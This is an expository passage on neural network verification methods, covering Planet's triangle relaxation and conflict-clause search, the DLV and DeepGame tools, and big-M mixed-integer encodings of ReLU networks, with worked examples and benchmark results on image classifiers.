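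These are the tightest linear constraints only if nothing but the lower bounds is known, though Ehlers presents them as the tightest. If c_1 lies in [0, 1] and c_2 in [0, 2], the constraints allow d = 2 when both inputs are 1. The convex hull for these ranges allows at most 1.5 there, because (1, 1) lies halfway between (1, 0), where the maximum is 1, and (1, 2), where it is 2. The looser constraints are still sound, and the search closes the gap once it has chosen which input is the largest.

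Max-pooling nodes also help to express properties. Urban and Miné describe Planet as a tool for convex input-output properties, where all the conditions on a violation must hold together. Local robustness, however, is violated if any one of the wrong labels scores at least as high as the correct one. Bunel and colleagues show how to express this "or" with a max-pooling node whose inputs are each wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. The violation is then the single condition that the node's output is at least 0, so one query covers all the labels.

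### Tightening the bounds with the property included

Planet computes its first bounds by interval arithmetic, uses them to build the relaxation, and adds the constraints that describe a violation. It then minimises and maximises each node's value subject to the resulting linear program's constraints to get new lower and upper bounds. Narrower bounds give smaller triangles, which may narrow the bounds again, so Planet can repeat the whole procedure several times.

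Each round requires solving two linear programs per node, which is far more work than interval arithmetic. But the resulting bounds are specific to the property being checked, because they need to cover only the inputs that might violate it.

The absolute-value network shows the effect of repeating the process. Suppose that a violation requires both y ≥ 0.6 + 0.5x and y ≥ 0.6 − 0.5x, with x in [−1, 1] as before. No such input exists, since |x| would have to be at least 1.2. The first relaxation cannot show this, because it allows x = 0 with y = 1. Tightening gives:

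| Round | Range of x at the start | Largest y the relaxation allows | Range of x that a violation still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 1] | 1 | [−0.8, 0.8] |
| 2 | [−0.8, 0.8] | 0.8 | [−0.4, 0.4] |
| 3 | [−0.4, 0.4] | 0.4 | None, because y must be at least 0.6 |

Planet returns UNSAT without assigning a phase to either node. If the bounds had been computed without the property, x would have kept its full range and the relaxation would not have changed.

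More often, tightening settles some phases and leaves others open. Ehlers's 2019 lecture gives an example with two inputs, x1 and x2, both in [0, 1]. The first hidden node computes ReLU(3·x1 − x2), the second computes ReLU(−x1 + 2·x2), and y is their sum. A violation requires y ≥ 2.5.

| Quantity | Interval arithmetic | After tightening | After fixing the first node and tightening again |
|---|---|---|---|
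| x1 | [0, 1] | [0.31, 1] | [0.68, 1] |
| Sum at first node | [−1, 3] | [−0.05, 3] | [1.04, 3] |
| Output of first node | [0, 3] | [0.71, 3] | Same as the sum |
| Sum at second node | [−1, 2] | [−1, 1.69] | [−1, 1.32] |
| Output of second node | [0, 2] | [0, 1.79] | [0, 1.46] |
| y | [0, 5] | [2.5, 3.59] | [2.5, 3.26] |

After the first tightening, the bounds on the first node's sum still allow slightly negative values. But its output must be at least 0.71, because the second node cannot supply the whole 2.5. An inactive node outputs 0, so the first node must be active. Planet then replaces the node's triangle with the exact equation d = c, which tightens the other bounds and, for example, more than doubles the lower bound on x1.

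The second node remains undecided, and further rounds would not settle the question, because real violations exist, such as the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, which gives y = 3. Ehlers calls the procedure "only a pre-processing step", since it seldom eliminates every ReLU. He also warns that the direction of rounding matters, because a computed bound that is slightly too narrow may cut off a true counterexample.

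Researchers still use the property to tighten a network's internal bounds. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a 2026 workshop paper, cites recent studies in which output constraints significantly improved precision.

### The search, one step at a time

Planet searches with the SAT solver MiniSat and the linear programming library GLPK. True/false variables represent the phases of the nodes. For a max-pooling node, these variables indicate which input is the largest, and clauses ensure that the solver selects one.

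Fixing a node's phase adds a constraint to the relaxation. For a ReLU with input sum c and output d, the relaxation already contains d ≥ 0 and d ≥ c, so the phase only needs to add an upper limit on d. The inactive phase adds d ≤ 0, which forces the output to 0 and the sum to 0 or below. The active phase adds d ≤ c, which makes the output equal to the sum.

The preprint mistakenly gives the constraint for an active node as "at least c", which is already part of the relaxation. The method needs equality. Under the printed constraint, the output of an active node could lie above the ReLU's graph, so a complete choice of phases could produce a false counterexample. Bunel and colleagues use equality in their account of Planet, and the encoding of a ReLU in Ehlers's lecture includes the missing upper limit.

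Each pass through the main loop starts with the SAT solver's unit propagation. If this ends in a contradiction and no choice is left to undo, the answer is UNSAT.

Planet next looks for phases that follow from the network's arithmetic. Suppose node a has an output in [0, 1] and feeds a later node, e = ReLU(a − 0.5). The sum at e lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so e could be active or inactive. Once the SAT solver makes a inactive, a outputs 0, the sum at e is −0.5, and e must be inactive too. Ehlers compares this inference to unit propagation. Planet finds the link between the two nodes by propagating bounds, so no clause has to state it beforehand. Propagation takes little time compared with solving a linear program, and the SAT solver doesn't have to guess the phases found this way.

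Planet solves a linear program only after this. The program contains the relaxation, the violation and the constraints for all phases chosen or derived so far. It also constrains the nodes without a phase, through their triangles, so an infeasible result rules out every way of completing the current choice of phases.

If the linear program is feasible, the search usually has to continue. Once every node has a phase, however, the triangle relaxation is exact at every node, so any solution of the linear program is a true behaviour of the network. Planet then reports SAT and returns the input. The search terminates because there are finitely many combinations of phases and every conflict permanently excludes at least one.

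### Short conflict clauses from elastic filtering

When the linear program is infeasible, the SAT solver needs a clause that records why. The simplest clause forbids the entire current choice of phases. If 100 nodes have a phase at that moment, this clause excludes only one of their 2^100 possible combinations, and the solver may soon reach the same contradiction with one irrelevant phase changed. A clause that names just two ReLU nodes excludes a quarter of all combinations, so it is better to find a small set of phases that already contradict one another.

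Planet uses elastic filtering for this, a technique for linear programs that Chinneck and Dravnieks published in 1991. It loosens each suspect constraint with a slack variable, which measures how far the solution breaks the constraint, and then minimises the total slack. Any constraint with positive slack in the solution is part of some conflict, so the filter makes it strict and solves the program again. When the program becomes infeasible, the constraints made strict along the way contain a conflict. In Planet the suspect constraints are those that fix phases, because the SAT solver's clauses can only refer to phases.

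Consider a layer with three nodes over the inputs x and z, both in [−1, 1]: p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(z) and r = ReLU(x − 0.5). The SAT solver has made p inactive, q active and r active. The first choice requires x ≤ 0 and the last x ≥ 0.5, so the linear program is infeasible. With slack variables s1, s2 and s3, the three phase constraints become:

- p ≤ 0 + s1
- q ≤ z + s2
- r ≤ x − 0.5 + s3

The smallest possible total slack is 0.5. If the LP solver puts all of it on s1, with x = 0.5, the filter makes the constraint on p strict and solves again. Now x cannot exceed 0, and the 0.5 moves to s3. The filter then makes the constraint on r strict as well, and the program becomes infeasible regardless of the slack on q. The conflict consists of "p inactive" and "r active", so the new clause is "p active or r inactive". The phase of q is not in the clause because it played no part in the contradiction.

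The set may not be the smallest possible. An optimal solution may spread the slack over several constraints, some of which belong to different conflicts, and the filter can then keep more phases than a single contradiction requires. The clause is still valid. Finding it requires solving several linear programs, while a plain clause requires none, so Planet saves time overall only if the short clause lets the solver avoid enough later dead ends.

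When the linear program for a partial choice of phases is infeasible, Planet has to work out which of those phases cause the infeasibility. Reluplex instead starts its conflict analysis from contradictory bounds on a single variable.

### Getting more from a feasible linear program

Planet also uses feasible linear programs to avoid solving later ones. In a feasible program's solution, some nodes without a chosen phase may be tight, meaning that they already satisfy the ReLU equation d = max(0, c). The solution would remain valid if the SAT solver fixed each tight node to its phase in that solution. Planet stores these phases together with those already chosen. If the SAT solver later tries any subset of the stored phases, the linear program must be feasible, so Planet does not solve it.

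A stored solution covers more when more nodes are tight. Planet therefore gives the LP solver an objective that pushes the nodes' values down, towards the lower edges of the triangles, where the true ReLU lies. The preprint writes this objective as minus the sum of the values, but defines linear programming as minimisation. The objective pushes the values down only if the solver maximises it. Ehlers (2019), in *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems Part II*, uses the maximisation convention.

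In the lecture's example, the first node was active and the second still open. If the objective is to minimise the sum of the two hidden outputs, which must be at least 2.5, one optimal solution is x1 = 5/6 and x2 = 0. The first node then outputs 2.5. The second has an input sum of −5/6 and an output of 0, so it is tight and matches the inactive phase. If the SAT solver makes the second node inactive, no new linear program is needed, because every node then has a phase and the input is a true counterexample.

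The objective favours tight nodes but doesn't guarantee them. The inputs x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.1 give the first node an output of 2.3. The second node's triangle allows an output of 0.2, although its sum is −0.6 and a real ReLU would output 0. The total is again 2.5, so this solution is equally good under the objective, but it is not a counterexample. In deeper networks with negative weights, raising one node's output can also improve the objective by lowering the values of later nodes.

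If neither propagation nor the linear program produces a conflict, the SAT solver chooses a phase for another node, and the loop repeats.

### Handwritten digits

Ehlers tested Planet on 500 instances about vehicle collisions, which were also used to compare it with general solvers, and on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The digit network was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images, and recognised 95.05% of the test images correctly. It has 784 inputs, compared with five for each ACAS Xu network that Reluplex analysed.

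The preprint gives the digit network's size as 1,341 nodes, but the layers it lists add up to 1,357. It also puts the number of phase combinations at 2^162, but the product printed beside that figure equals 2^210, or about 1.6 × 10^63. Each node with a choice of phases contributes a factor of at least 2, so at most 210 nodes can have such a choice. The others are inputs or compute linear functions. The digit network has fewer phase combinations than an ACAS Xu network, which has 2^300, despite having several times as many nodes. Neither error affects the answers that Planet returned.

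In one group of queries, Planet searched for an image that the network classifies very confidently as a "2", meaning that the score for "2" exceeds every other score by a given margin.

| Required margin | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 | Image found in 4 min 25 s |
| 30 | Image found in 32 min 35 s |
| 35 | Timeout |
| 50 | Proof that no such image exists |

The largest margin that any image can reach is therefore at least 30 and less than 50. The query at 35 ran out of time, so the exact value remained unknown. This pattern is expected of the method. A low margin leaves many solutions for the search to find, and a very high one probably conflicts with the relaxation after only a few choices. Close to the true maximum, solutions are rare or absent but the relaxation does not rule them out, so the solver must work through many combinations of phases.

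These queries cover all possible images, so they reveal behavior of the network that tests on real digits would not. However, they are not safety properties, and an image with a high margin need not look like a "2" to a person.

The other queries concerned local robustness. For one image of a digit, Planet proved in 1 min 46.8 s that noise of up to 8% on each pixel cannot change the label, but at 12% it timed out. All 784 pixels can change independently, so the input region has many more dimensions than those in the aircraft study. Splitting on phases suits this problem because the number of phases to choose doesn't grow with the number of pixels.

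Independent noise on every pixel is not very realistic, and Ehlers also tried a smooth-noise model that limits how sharply the noise can vary between neighbouring pixels. Planet proved robustness under this model in 9 min 2.4 s. The limits on neighbouring pixels are linear constraints between inputs. Interval arithmetic could not use them, but Planet can include them in each linear program.

The study shows that the method can handle a small image classifier with pooling layers, but it includes too few queries, all on a single network, to estimate how often such proofs would succeed on other images or networks. The timeouts at 35 and 12% are close to queries that Planet solved, which suggests that running times rise steeply as the queries get harder.

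### What the method left undone

Ehlers names the lack of a branching heuristic as a limitation of Planet. The SAT solver chooses the next phase using general-purpose rules that ignore a node's layer and how much a phase would tighten the relaxation. Reluplex, by contrast, counted failed repairs and split on the nodes with the most.

Bunel and colleagues found two further weaknesses when they recast Planet as branch and bound. Planet returns a counterexample only after it has found a complete and consistent set of phases, and has no heuristic search that might find one sooner. It also keeps the relaxation's original bounds after a split. Fixing one phase often narrows the ranges of other nodes, so recomputing the bounds would shrink their triangles for the rest of that branch. Bunel's group built a variant that recomputes all the bounds at every split. This can be very slow, and on some problems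 updating only some of the layers was enough.

The method also depends on piecewise linear activation functions. A smooth function such as the sigmoid has no finite set of linear phases for a SAT solver to choose from. A linear relaxation could still enclose its graph, but no choice of phases would make the linear program exact.

Ehlers released Planet hoping to encourage the joint development of verification tools and network architectures that are easier to verify. In *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems Part V*, Ehlers (2019) again argued that scalability requires developing learning and verification methods together. He cited a training method by Xiao and colleagues that favours networks whose ReLUs seldom change phase near the training data, and which they reported made verification 4 to 13 times faster. Such training leaves fewer phases open before the search starts. Planet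 tries to achieve the same reduction by tightening bounds on a network that has already been trained.

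## DLV: search a discretised region layer by layer

DLV (Deep Learning Verification), a tool by Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska, Sen Wang and Min Wu at Oxford, makes a finite set of small changes to one image and runs the network to see whether any of them alters the label. If none does, it moves to the next layer and searches again with finer changes. Reluplex and Planet instead write the whole network as constraints and decide between phases.

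DLV was designed to cope with the size of image classifiers. One digit classifier that Huang and colleagues tested has 21,632 nodes in its first hidden layer alone, compared with 300 ReLUs in a whole ACAS Xu network. They doubted that encoding the full network, as Reluplex does, would scale to practical sizes. They also pointed out that digital images are discrete. Each colour value of a pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, so any neighbourhood of an image contains finitely many other images, and a program could in principle test them all.

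In practice there are far too many variants to test them all. If each of the 784 pixels in a digit image can rise by one level, fall by one level or stay the same, there are 3^784 variants, or about 10^374. Much of the theory behind DLV therefore concerns when a smaller set of tests is enough.

### Regions, manipulations and ladders

For a given image, the values of the nodes in each layer define a point in a space with one dimension per node. The user specifies a region around this point, and the network is safe in the general sense if it gives every point in the region the same label. In the input layer, this property is local robustness, but DLV also works with regions in hidden layers.

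A manipulation changes some of a layer's values, for example by raising one of them by 1. Users can choose manipulations that imitate scratches, bad weather or a different camera angle. The points before and after a manipulation are opposite corners of a box. The manipulations available at each point must be valid, which means that their boxes together surround the point.

A ladder is a sequence of points that starts at the original point. Each later point is reached by applying one valid manipulation to the point before it, and the ladder ends when the next step would leave the region. Several manipulations are possible at each point, so the ladders form a tree. The set of ladders is complete if the tree includes every possible branch, and covering if the boxes along the ladders cover the whole region. A network is safe with respect to a set of manipulations if the label never changes along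 any ladder in a complete and covering set.

This second kind of safety is weaker because DLV tests only the corners of the boxes, and a label might change inside a box and change back before the next corner. Huang and colleagues call a manipulation minimal if no finer steps would pass through a point whose label differs from the labels at both ends. When the manipulation is minimal and both ends have the same label, everything in the box has that label too.

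The absolute-value network, which labels an input "large" if |x| ≥ 0.5 and "small" otherwise, shows the difference. Take the input 0.6 and the region from −0.6 to 1.8. With steps of 1.2, the ladders reach only −0.6, 0.6 and 1.8, which are all "large". The network is therefore safe with respect to these manipulations, although every input between −0.5 and 0.5 is "small". The step from 0.6 to −0.6 isn't minimal. With steps of 0.6, the search also tests 0 and finds the change of label.

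Two theorems connect the notions of safety:

- Theorem 1: if a network is safe in the general sense, it is safe with respect to any set of manipulations.
- Theorem 2: if a network is safe with respect to a set of manipulations, and these are minimal, it is safe in the general sense.

A label change on a ladder therefore always refutes general safety in that layer, but the absence of one proves it only if the manipulations are minimal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that checking minimality is generally intractable for a deep network, so in practice they keep refining the manipulations. In a discrete space, this can continue at most until each step is a single unit.

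### Refinement from one layer to the next

DLV refines its manipulations by moving deeper into the network. The authors justify this with the view that deep networks gradually transform images until a linear classifier can separate the classes. They start at a layer chosen by the user and repeat three steps:

1. Choose a region in the current layer that, when mapped back, covers the region in the previous layer.
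2. Choose manipulations that refine those of the previous layer.
3. Search the ladders for a change of label. If there is none, report that the network is safe for this region and these manipulations, and continue with the next layer.

The search ends when it finds a misclassification or reaches the output layer.

Suppose a manipulation in one layer leads from point p to point q, and the network maps these points to p′ and q′ in the next layer. The manipulation is refinable if a chain of manipulations in the next layer leads from p′ to q′. The chain may contain intermediate points, which give DLV more places to test. By Theorem 3, if every manipulation is refinable, safety with respect to the manipulations in the deeper layer implies safety with respect to those in the layer before.

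The covering condition in step 1 likewise carries general safety from a deeper layer back to the input. A proof for the original image would thus need minimal manipulations in only one layer, and the rest would follow from Theorem 2.

Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, checks the conditions that link neighbouring layers. The refinement condition is a quantified formula in linear real arithmetic, which requires that for every point and every manipulation in the earlier layer, a suitable chain exists in the later one. Neural network verifiers that use SMT solvers usually encode the whole network as a single formula, but DLV never passes Z3 such a formula.

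The exact condition tended to force very small steps in the deeper layer, which made the number of points unmanageable. DLV therefore uses a weaker condition with a precision ε. The chain no longer has to end at q′, but q′ must lie in the box between two consecutive points of the chain, and these points must be at most ε apart. DLV adjusts the step size and the chain length until Z3 confirms the condition. Theorem 3 does not cover this version, because q′ itself may never be tested.

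### A class change that nine points miss

Huang and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small network with two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 ReLU nodes and two outputs. The network classifies points in the plane as above or below a curve. They trained it on 5,000 points, and its accuracy is above 99%.

The input is (3.59, 1.11). The region extends by 1 in each direction, so it covers [2.59, 4.59] × [0.11, 2.11]. A manipulation moves one or both coordinates by exactly 1. This gives nine test points, the original and eight around it:

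| | First coordinate 2.59 | First coordinate 3.59 | First coordinate 4.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second coordinate 2.11 | same class | same class | same class |
| Second coordinate 1.11 | same class | original input | same class |
| Second coordinate 0.11 | same class | same class | same class |

The curve runs through the region, so the class changes inside it, but the network assigns all nine points the same class. DLV correctly reports that the network is safe with respect to these manipulations, but the network is still unsafe in the general sense.

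DLV then moves to the first hidden layer. It selects two of the 20 nodes, numbers 17 and 19, and lets their values vary by 3.6 and 3.52 in either direction. With the precision ε set to 0.1, it computes manipulations that refine the input-layer ones. Mapped back to the plane, the refined set includes a point of the other class, so DLV reports that the network is unsafe. Stopping at the input layer would have given a "safe" result for a region that contains misclassified points.

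### Shortcuts for large networks

DLV could vary every input in the two-dimensional example, but for an image network it has to select a few nodes in the starting layer. It selects those whose values are furthest from the layer's average. Huang and colleagues regard these values as the layer's most explicit knowledge and expect that changing them is most likely to alter the label. Selecting nodes by derivatives worked less well in their experiments. In each deeper layer, DLV selects nodes that depend on those already selected, again giving priority to extreme values.

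Even the selected nodes are too many to search together. A manipulation moves each selected value up, down or not at all, so 150 nodes allow 3^150 − 1 manipulations at a single point, or about 4 × 10^71. DLV therefore divides the selected nodes into small groups, called features, and searches each group separately. With five nodes per feature, there are 30 features with 242 manipulations each, or 7,260 in total.

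This saving depends on the assumption that features are independent, so that the order in which DLV changes them doesn't matter. Huang and colleagues motivate the assumption with the idea that natural images consist of features with far fewer dimensions than the image itself, but they don't prove that it holds for the networks they test. Later layers combine values from many nodes, so a particular combination of changes to two features could change the label even if neither change would do so alone.

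DLV combines features by single-path or multi-path search. Single-path search changes them one after another in a fixed order, starting with the most prominent. Multi-path search tries different orders, which can lead to misclassified images closer to the original. There are too many orders to enumerate, so the tool samples them by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out random continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. This search is guaranteed to converge only with infinite sampling.

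A change in a hidden layer matters only if some image can produce it, so DLV works backwards from the changed values, one layer at a time. It uses Z3 to solve for the previous layer's values when a layer is piecewise linear, and it can apply the inverse directly when the layer is a sigmoid. For a max-pooling layer, it replaces only the largest of the original values in each patch.

If Z3 finds no earlier-layer values that produce the point, DLV discards it. Otherwise it runs the reconstructed image through the network and compares the labels. Several images may lead to the same hidden values, but the later layers then compute the same output for all of them, so checking one image is enough.

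### Tests on image classifiers

Huang and colleagues ran the image tests on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The four datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes), the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark with 43 classes, and ImageNet with 1,000 classes. They used VGG16, a 16-layer network, for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Parameters in the network | Starting layer | Maximum number of nodes changed | Time to find a misclassified image |
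|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600,810 | First hidden | 150 of 21,632 | Up to several minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,250,858 | First hidden | 500 | Seconds to 20 minutes |
| Traffic signs | Not given | First hidden | 1,000 | Seconds to about 20 minutes |
| ImageNet (VGG16) | 138,357,544 | Second | 20,000 of 3,211,264 | Not given |

In all four tests, each selected value could change by 1 in either direction, the precision was 1.0 and each feature had five nodes. These settings weaken the argument from discrete pixels, because the values in a hidden layer are real numbers and the experiments do not establish that a step of 1 is minimal there.

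On MNIST, DLV found a label change for most images by altering no more than 100 nodes, and for some by altering fewer than 30. With the search limited to 40 nodes, about 0.2% of the first hidden layer, it could work through all the layers and report some images safe.

The result depends on this limit. As the number of nodes increased from 25 to 145 in steps of 20, one CIFAR-10 image remained safe up to 125 nodes, but at 145 the network labelled it a truck.

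The traffic-sign experiments used multi-path search. In about 20 minutes, DLV altered a stop sign that the network had recognised with confidence 1.0 so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30, with confidence 0.79. DLV took only seconds to get an 80 limit classified as a 30 limit, with confidence 0.99. It also easily got a "go right" sign classified as "go straight".

DLV changed VGG16's label for one street sign to "bird house" by altering 6,346 values, about 0.2% of those in the second layer. For another sign, it found no misclassification when altering 20,000 values and reported the image safe. No other exact or near-exact method of the time had handled a network of nearly this size. But DLV reported the image safe after testing only selected points and varying only 0.6% of one layer's values, whereas Reluplex and Planet covered every input in the region. Researchers came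 to disagree about whether such a result counts as verification.

The misclassified images are easier to assess, because anyone can run the network on them. Some of the changes to CIFAR-10 images were clearly visible, though a person would still have recognised the object. The paper presents most of these tests through individual images, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

### DLV as an attack

To measure such a rate, Huang and colleagues compared DLV with two methods that search for misclassified images without attempting a proof. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then changes all the pixels accordingly by the same amount. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) uses derivatives to find the pixels that most influence the label and changes only those.

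The comparison used 500 random MNIST images. DLV searched a single path from the first hidden layer.

| Method and setting | Images with a changed label | Mean Euclidean distance | Mean Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, pixel change 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, pixel change 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM, pixel change 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV, up to 75 nodes | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
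| DLV, up to 150 nodes | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV, up to 450 nodes | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA, parameter θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA, parameter θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The distances measure how far the misclassified images are from the originals. They are presumably averages per pixel, because an unscaled Manhattan distance can never be smaller than the Euclidean one.

At the highest settings the three methods succeed almost equally often, but JSMA needs much smaller changes than DLV, which in turn needs smaller ones than FGSM. DLV took one to two minutes per image. JSMA took about ten minutes, but it searched for a change to each of the ten classes, so the DLV paper describes their running times as comparable. FGSM was the fastest.

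DLV was therefore a competent attack but not the best one available. The 2% of images on which it failed at 450 nodes are not proven robust, since a single path explores only a small part of the region. Multi-path search did better on the one image shown, a handwritten 7. DLV turned it into a 3 at a Euclidean distance of 0.14, compared with 0.17 for JSMA, though this search may take longer.

### From minimal manipulations to Lipschitz constants

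The Oxford group soon dropped the layer-by-layer refinement. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) changed only the input image and needed no access to the network's weights. It found features with SIFT, a computer-vision algorithm that picks out distinctive parts of an image. It treated the search as a game in which one player selects a feature and the other changes pixels within it, and used Monte Carlo tree search to choose the moves. On the network that won a traffic-light recognition contest, changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input values altered the label, and the search took 0.3 seconds per image.

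The paper also replaced minimality with a condition on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change as the input changes. In the absolute-value network this constant is 1. At x = 0.6 the output is 0.1 above the threshold for "large", so no input within 0.1 can be "small". If the test points are at most 0.2 apart, every input between two neighbouring points is within 0.1 of one of them. The steps of 1.2 that missed the class change fail this condition. The steps of 0.6 found the change but also fail the condition, which is sufficient but not necessary.

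Wicker and colleagues stated the condition using a single gap for the whole network, the smallest difference in confidence between any two inputs of different classes. For a continuous network over real-valued inputs, this gap shrinks to zero at a decision boundary, so no positive step size satisfies the condition. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) instead used the margin at each test point, as in the example above.

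The DeepGame tool estimates the maximum safe radius, the distance from an image to the nearest misclassified one. It places a grid with spacing τ over the neighbourhood and searches for the nearest misclassified grid point. If the classification margins are large enough for the spacing, the true radius is smaller than this estimate by at most half the diagonal of a grid cell. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the diagonal is 28τ, so the Euclidean error is at most 14τ.

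The grid is too large to search completely, so DeepGame reports upper and lower bounds on the true radius that approach each other over time. Tree search lowers the upper bound by finding closer misclassified images, and A* search raises the lower bound by ruling out larger and larger distances. For one MNIST image the bounds were 2.84 and 0.012, which leaves the radius almost undetermined. An iteration of the A* search could take hours once the tree had grown.

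Wu and colleagues also compared DeepGame with DLV as attacks, using 1,000 images from each dataset and a limit of ten minutes per image. On MNIST, DLV changed 13.02 pixels on average and took 181 seconds, while DeepGame changed 6.11 and took 4 seconds. On CIFAR-10, DLV changed 3.52 pixels on average in 158 seconds, and DeepGame changed 2.86 in 5 seconds. DeepGame used a version of A* that gives up the lower bound for speed, so these times don't measure how long a guarantee takes.

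DLV's developers later described it as an exhaustive search of a finite region that scales to VGG16. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) adds that a Lipschitz constant can guarantee the minimality assumed in DLV. It places DLV among methods with converging bounds, and Reluplex, Planet and the mixed-integer encodings among those with deterministic guarantees.

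*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) classifies the game-based search as incomplete. It describes an extension to video that perturbs the apparent motion between frames, and reports that certification in general remained limited to low-dimensional models. Work on complete verifiers has concentrated on the phases that DLV avoided. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes such tools as searching a network's piecewise-linear structure exactly.

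## The first mixed-integer encodings: give the whole network to a general solver

Reluplex, Planet and DLV each came with a new program to control the search. Several other groups in 2017 instead translated the network and the property into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and left the search to CPLEX or Gurobi, two existing commercial solvers.

A ReLU node needs only a few linear constraints and one 0/1 variable, so the translation is short. Commercial solvers contain decades of work on branch and bound, and they can use many processor cores. They can also optimise, so a user can compute the distance to the nearest misclassified image instead of testing one distance after another.

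### The big-M encoding

Let c again be a node's weighted sum and d its output. The encoding adds a variable z, which must be 0 or 1, and a constant M large enough that c always lies between −M and M. It has four constraints:

- d ≥ 0
- d ≥ c
- d ≤ c + M(1 − z)
- d ≤ Mz

The variable z represents the phase, and checking both of its values shows that the constraints describe a ReLU exactly.

If z = 1, the third constraint becomes d ≤ c. Together with d ≥ c this gives d = c, and d ≥ 0 then requires c ≥ 0, so the node is active. The fourth constraint becomes d ≤ M, which excludes nothing because c never exceeds M.

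If z = 0, the node is inactive. The fourth constraint becomes d ≤ 0, so d = 0, and d ≥ c then requires c ≤ 0. The third constraint becomes 0 ≤ c + M, which always holds because c is never below −M.

Every solution therefore has d = max(0, c). Conversely, the true output satisfies the constraints, with z = 1 when c is positive and z = 0 when c is negative. When c = 0, the output is 0 and either value of z works.

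Cheng and colleagues list two more constraints, c ≤ Mz and c ≥ −M(1 − z), but both already follow from the other four. Their proof uses a lemma that z = 1 exactly when c ≥ 0. This is wrong at c = 0, where z can be either 0 or 1, but the error does not affect the result. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) proves a similar encoding correct and treats a sum of 0 separately. Lomuscio and Maganti use the same four constraints, except that their variable is 1 when the node is inactive.

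### Why the size of M matters

Any large enough M gives a correct encoding, but the solver starts from a relaxation in which z can take any value between 0 and 1, and a large M makes this relaxation weak. Adding the two upper limits on d eliminates z and gives 2d ≤ c + M, or d ≤ (c + M)/2.

In the absolute-value network with x in [−1, 1], the relaxation therefore allows a up to (x + M)/2 and b up to (−x + M)/2, so y = a + b can be as large as M:

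| M | Largest y that the relaxation allows | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With M = 10, the relaxation allows x = 0 with both phase variables at 0.5 and both outputs at 5. This is much worse than interval arithmetic, which gave a maximum of 2.

Suppose a violation requires y ≥ 1.5. With M = 1 the relaxation is infeasible, which proves the property without a split. With M = 10, y can still be as large as 5.5 in each case after the solver splits on node a, so it must also split on node b and check all four combinations of phases. In practice a commercial solver would tighten some of these bounds itself.

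M cannot be too small either. With M = 0.5, the constraints d ≥ c and d ≤ Mz exclude every input outside [−0.5, 0.5]. The solver would then wrongly report that y < 0.6 always holds, although x = 1 gives y = 1. An encoding needs values of M that are as small as possible but guaranteed to be large enough.

### Two bounds instead of M

A node's sum seldom has a range that is symmetric around 0. In November 2017, Tjeng and Tedrake (2017), in *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replaced M with separate lower and upper bounds, l and u. When l is negative and u is positive, the two upper limits become:

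- d ≤ c − l(1 − z)
- d ≤ uz

A stable node, whose phase the bounds already fix, needs no 0/1 variable in either this encoding or the Munich one.

Relaxing z now gives exactly the triangle that Planet uses. To see this, multiply the first limit by u and the second by −l, which are both positive, and add them:

ud − ld ≤ uc − ul(1 − z) − ulz

The terms containing z cancel, which leaves (u − l)d ≤ u(c − l), or

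d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

This is Planet's upper constraint. Conversely, at any point of the triangle, z = d/u satisfies both limits, so the relaxed encoding excludes no point that Planet allows. Ehlers had suggested adding his linear approximation to integer programs as well as to SMT instances. This would strengthen the relaxation of an encoding that uses a single M, but an encoding that uses the same l and u as Planet already implies his ReLU constraints.

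The triangle is the tightest relaxation for c and d alone, but c is a sum of several values. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a node with the sum x1 + x2 − 1.5, where both inputs lie in [0, 1]. The sum ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 it is −0.5, so the true output is 0, but the triangle allows 0.25. The constraint d ≤ 0.5·x2 holds for every true output and rules out this point.

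The error can be arbitrarily large, even for a fixed number of inputs, because it grows with the range of the inputs. Anderson and colleagues derived stronger encodings that take the individual inputs into account. On verification problems for digit classifiers, the stronger encodings cut Gurobi's solving time by orders of magnitude.

### Earlier uses of the encoding

The big-M method predates these groups' work. Cheng's group describes it as well known, and Dutta, Jha and colleagues cite optimisation textbooks for it in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Fischetti and Jo acknowledged in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (December 2017) that they could not claim their model as new, because Serra and colleagues had independently proposed a similar one.

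Katz and colleagues had already given whole ReLU networks to a commercial solver, Gurobi, in February 2017, as a baseline for Reluplex. The Munich paper of May 2017 went further by building a verification method around the encoding and studying how to make it fast.

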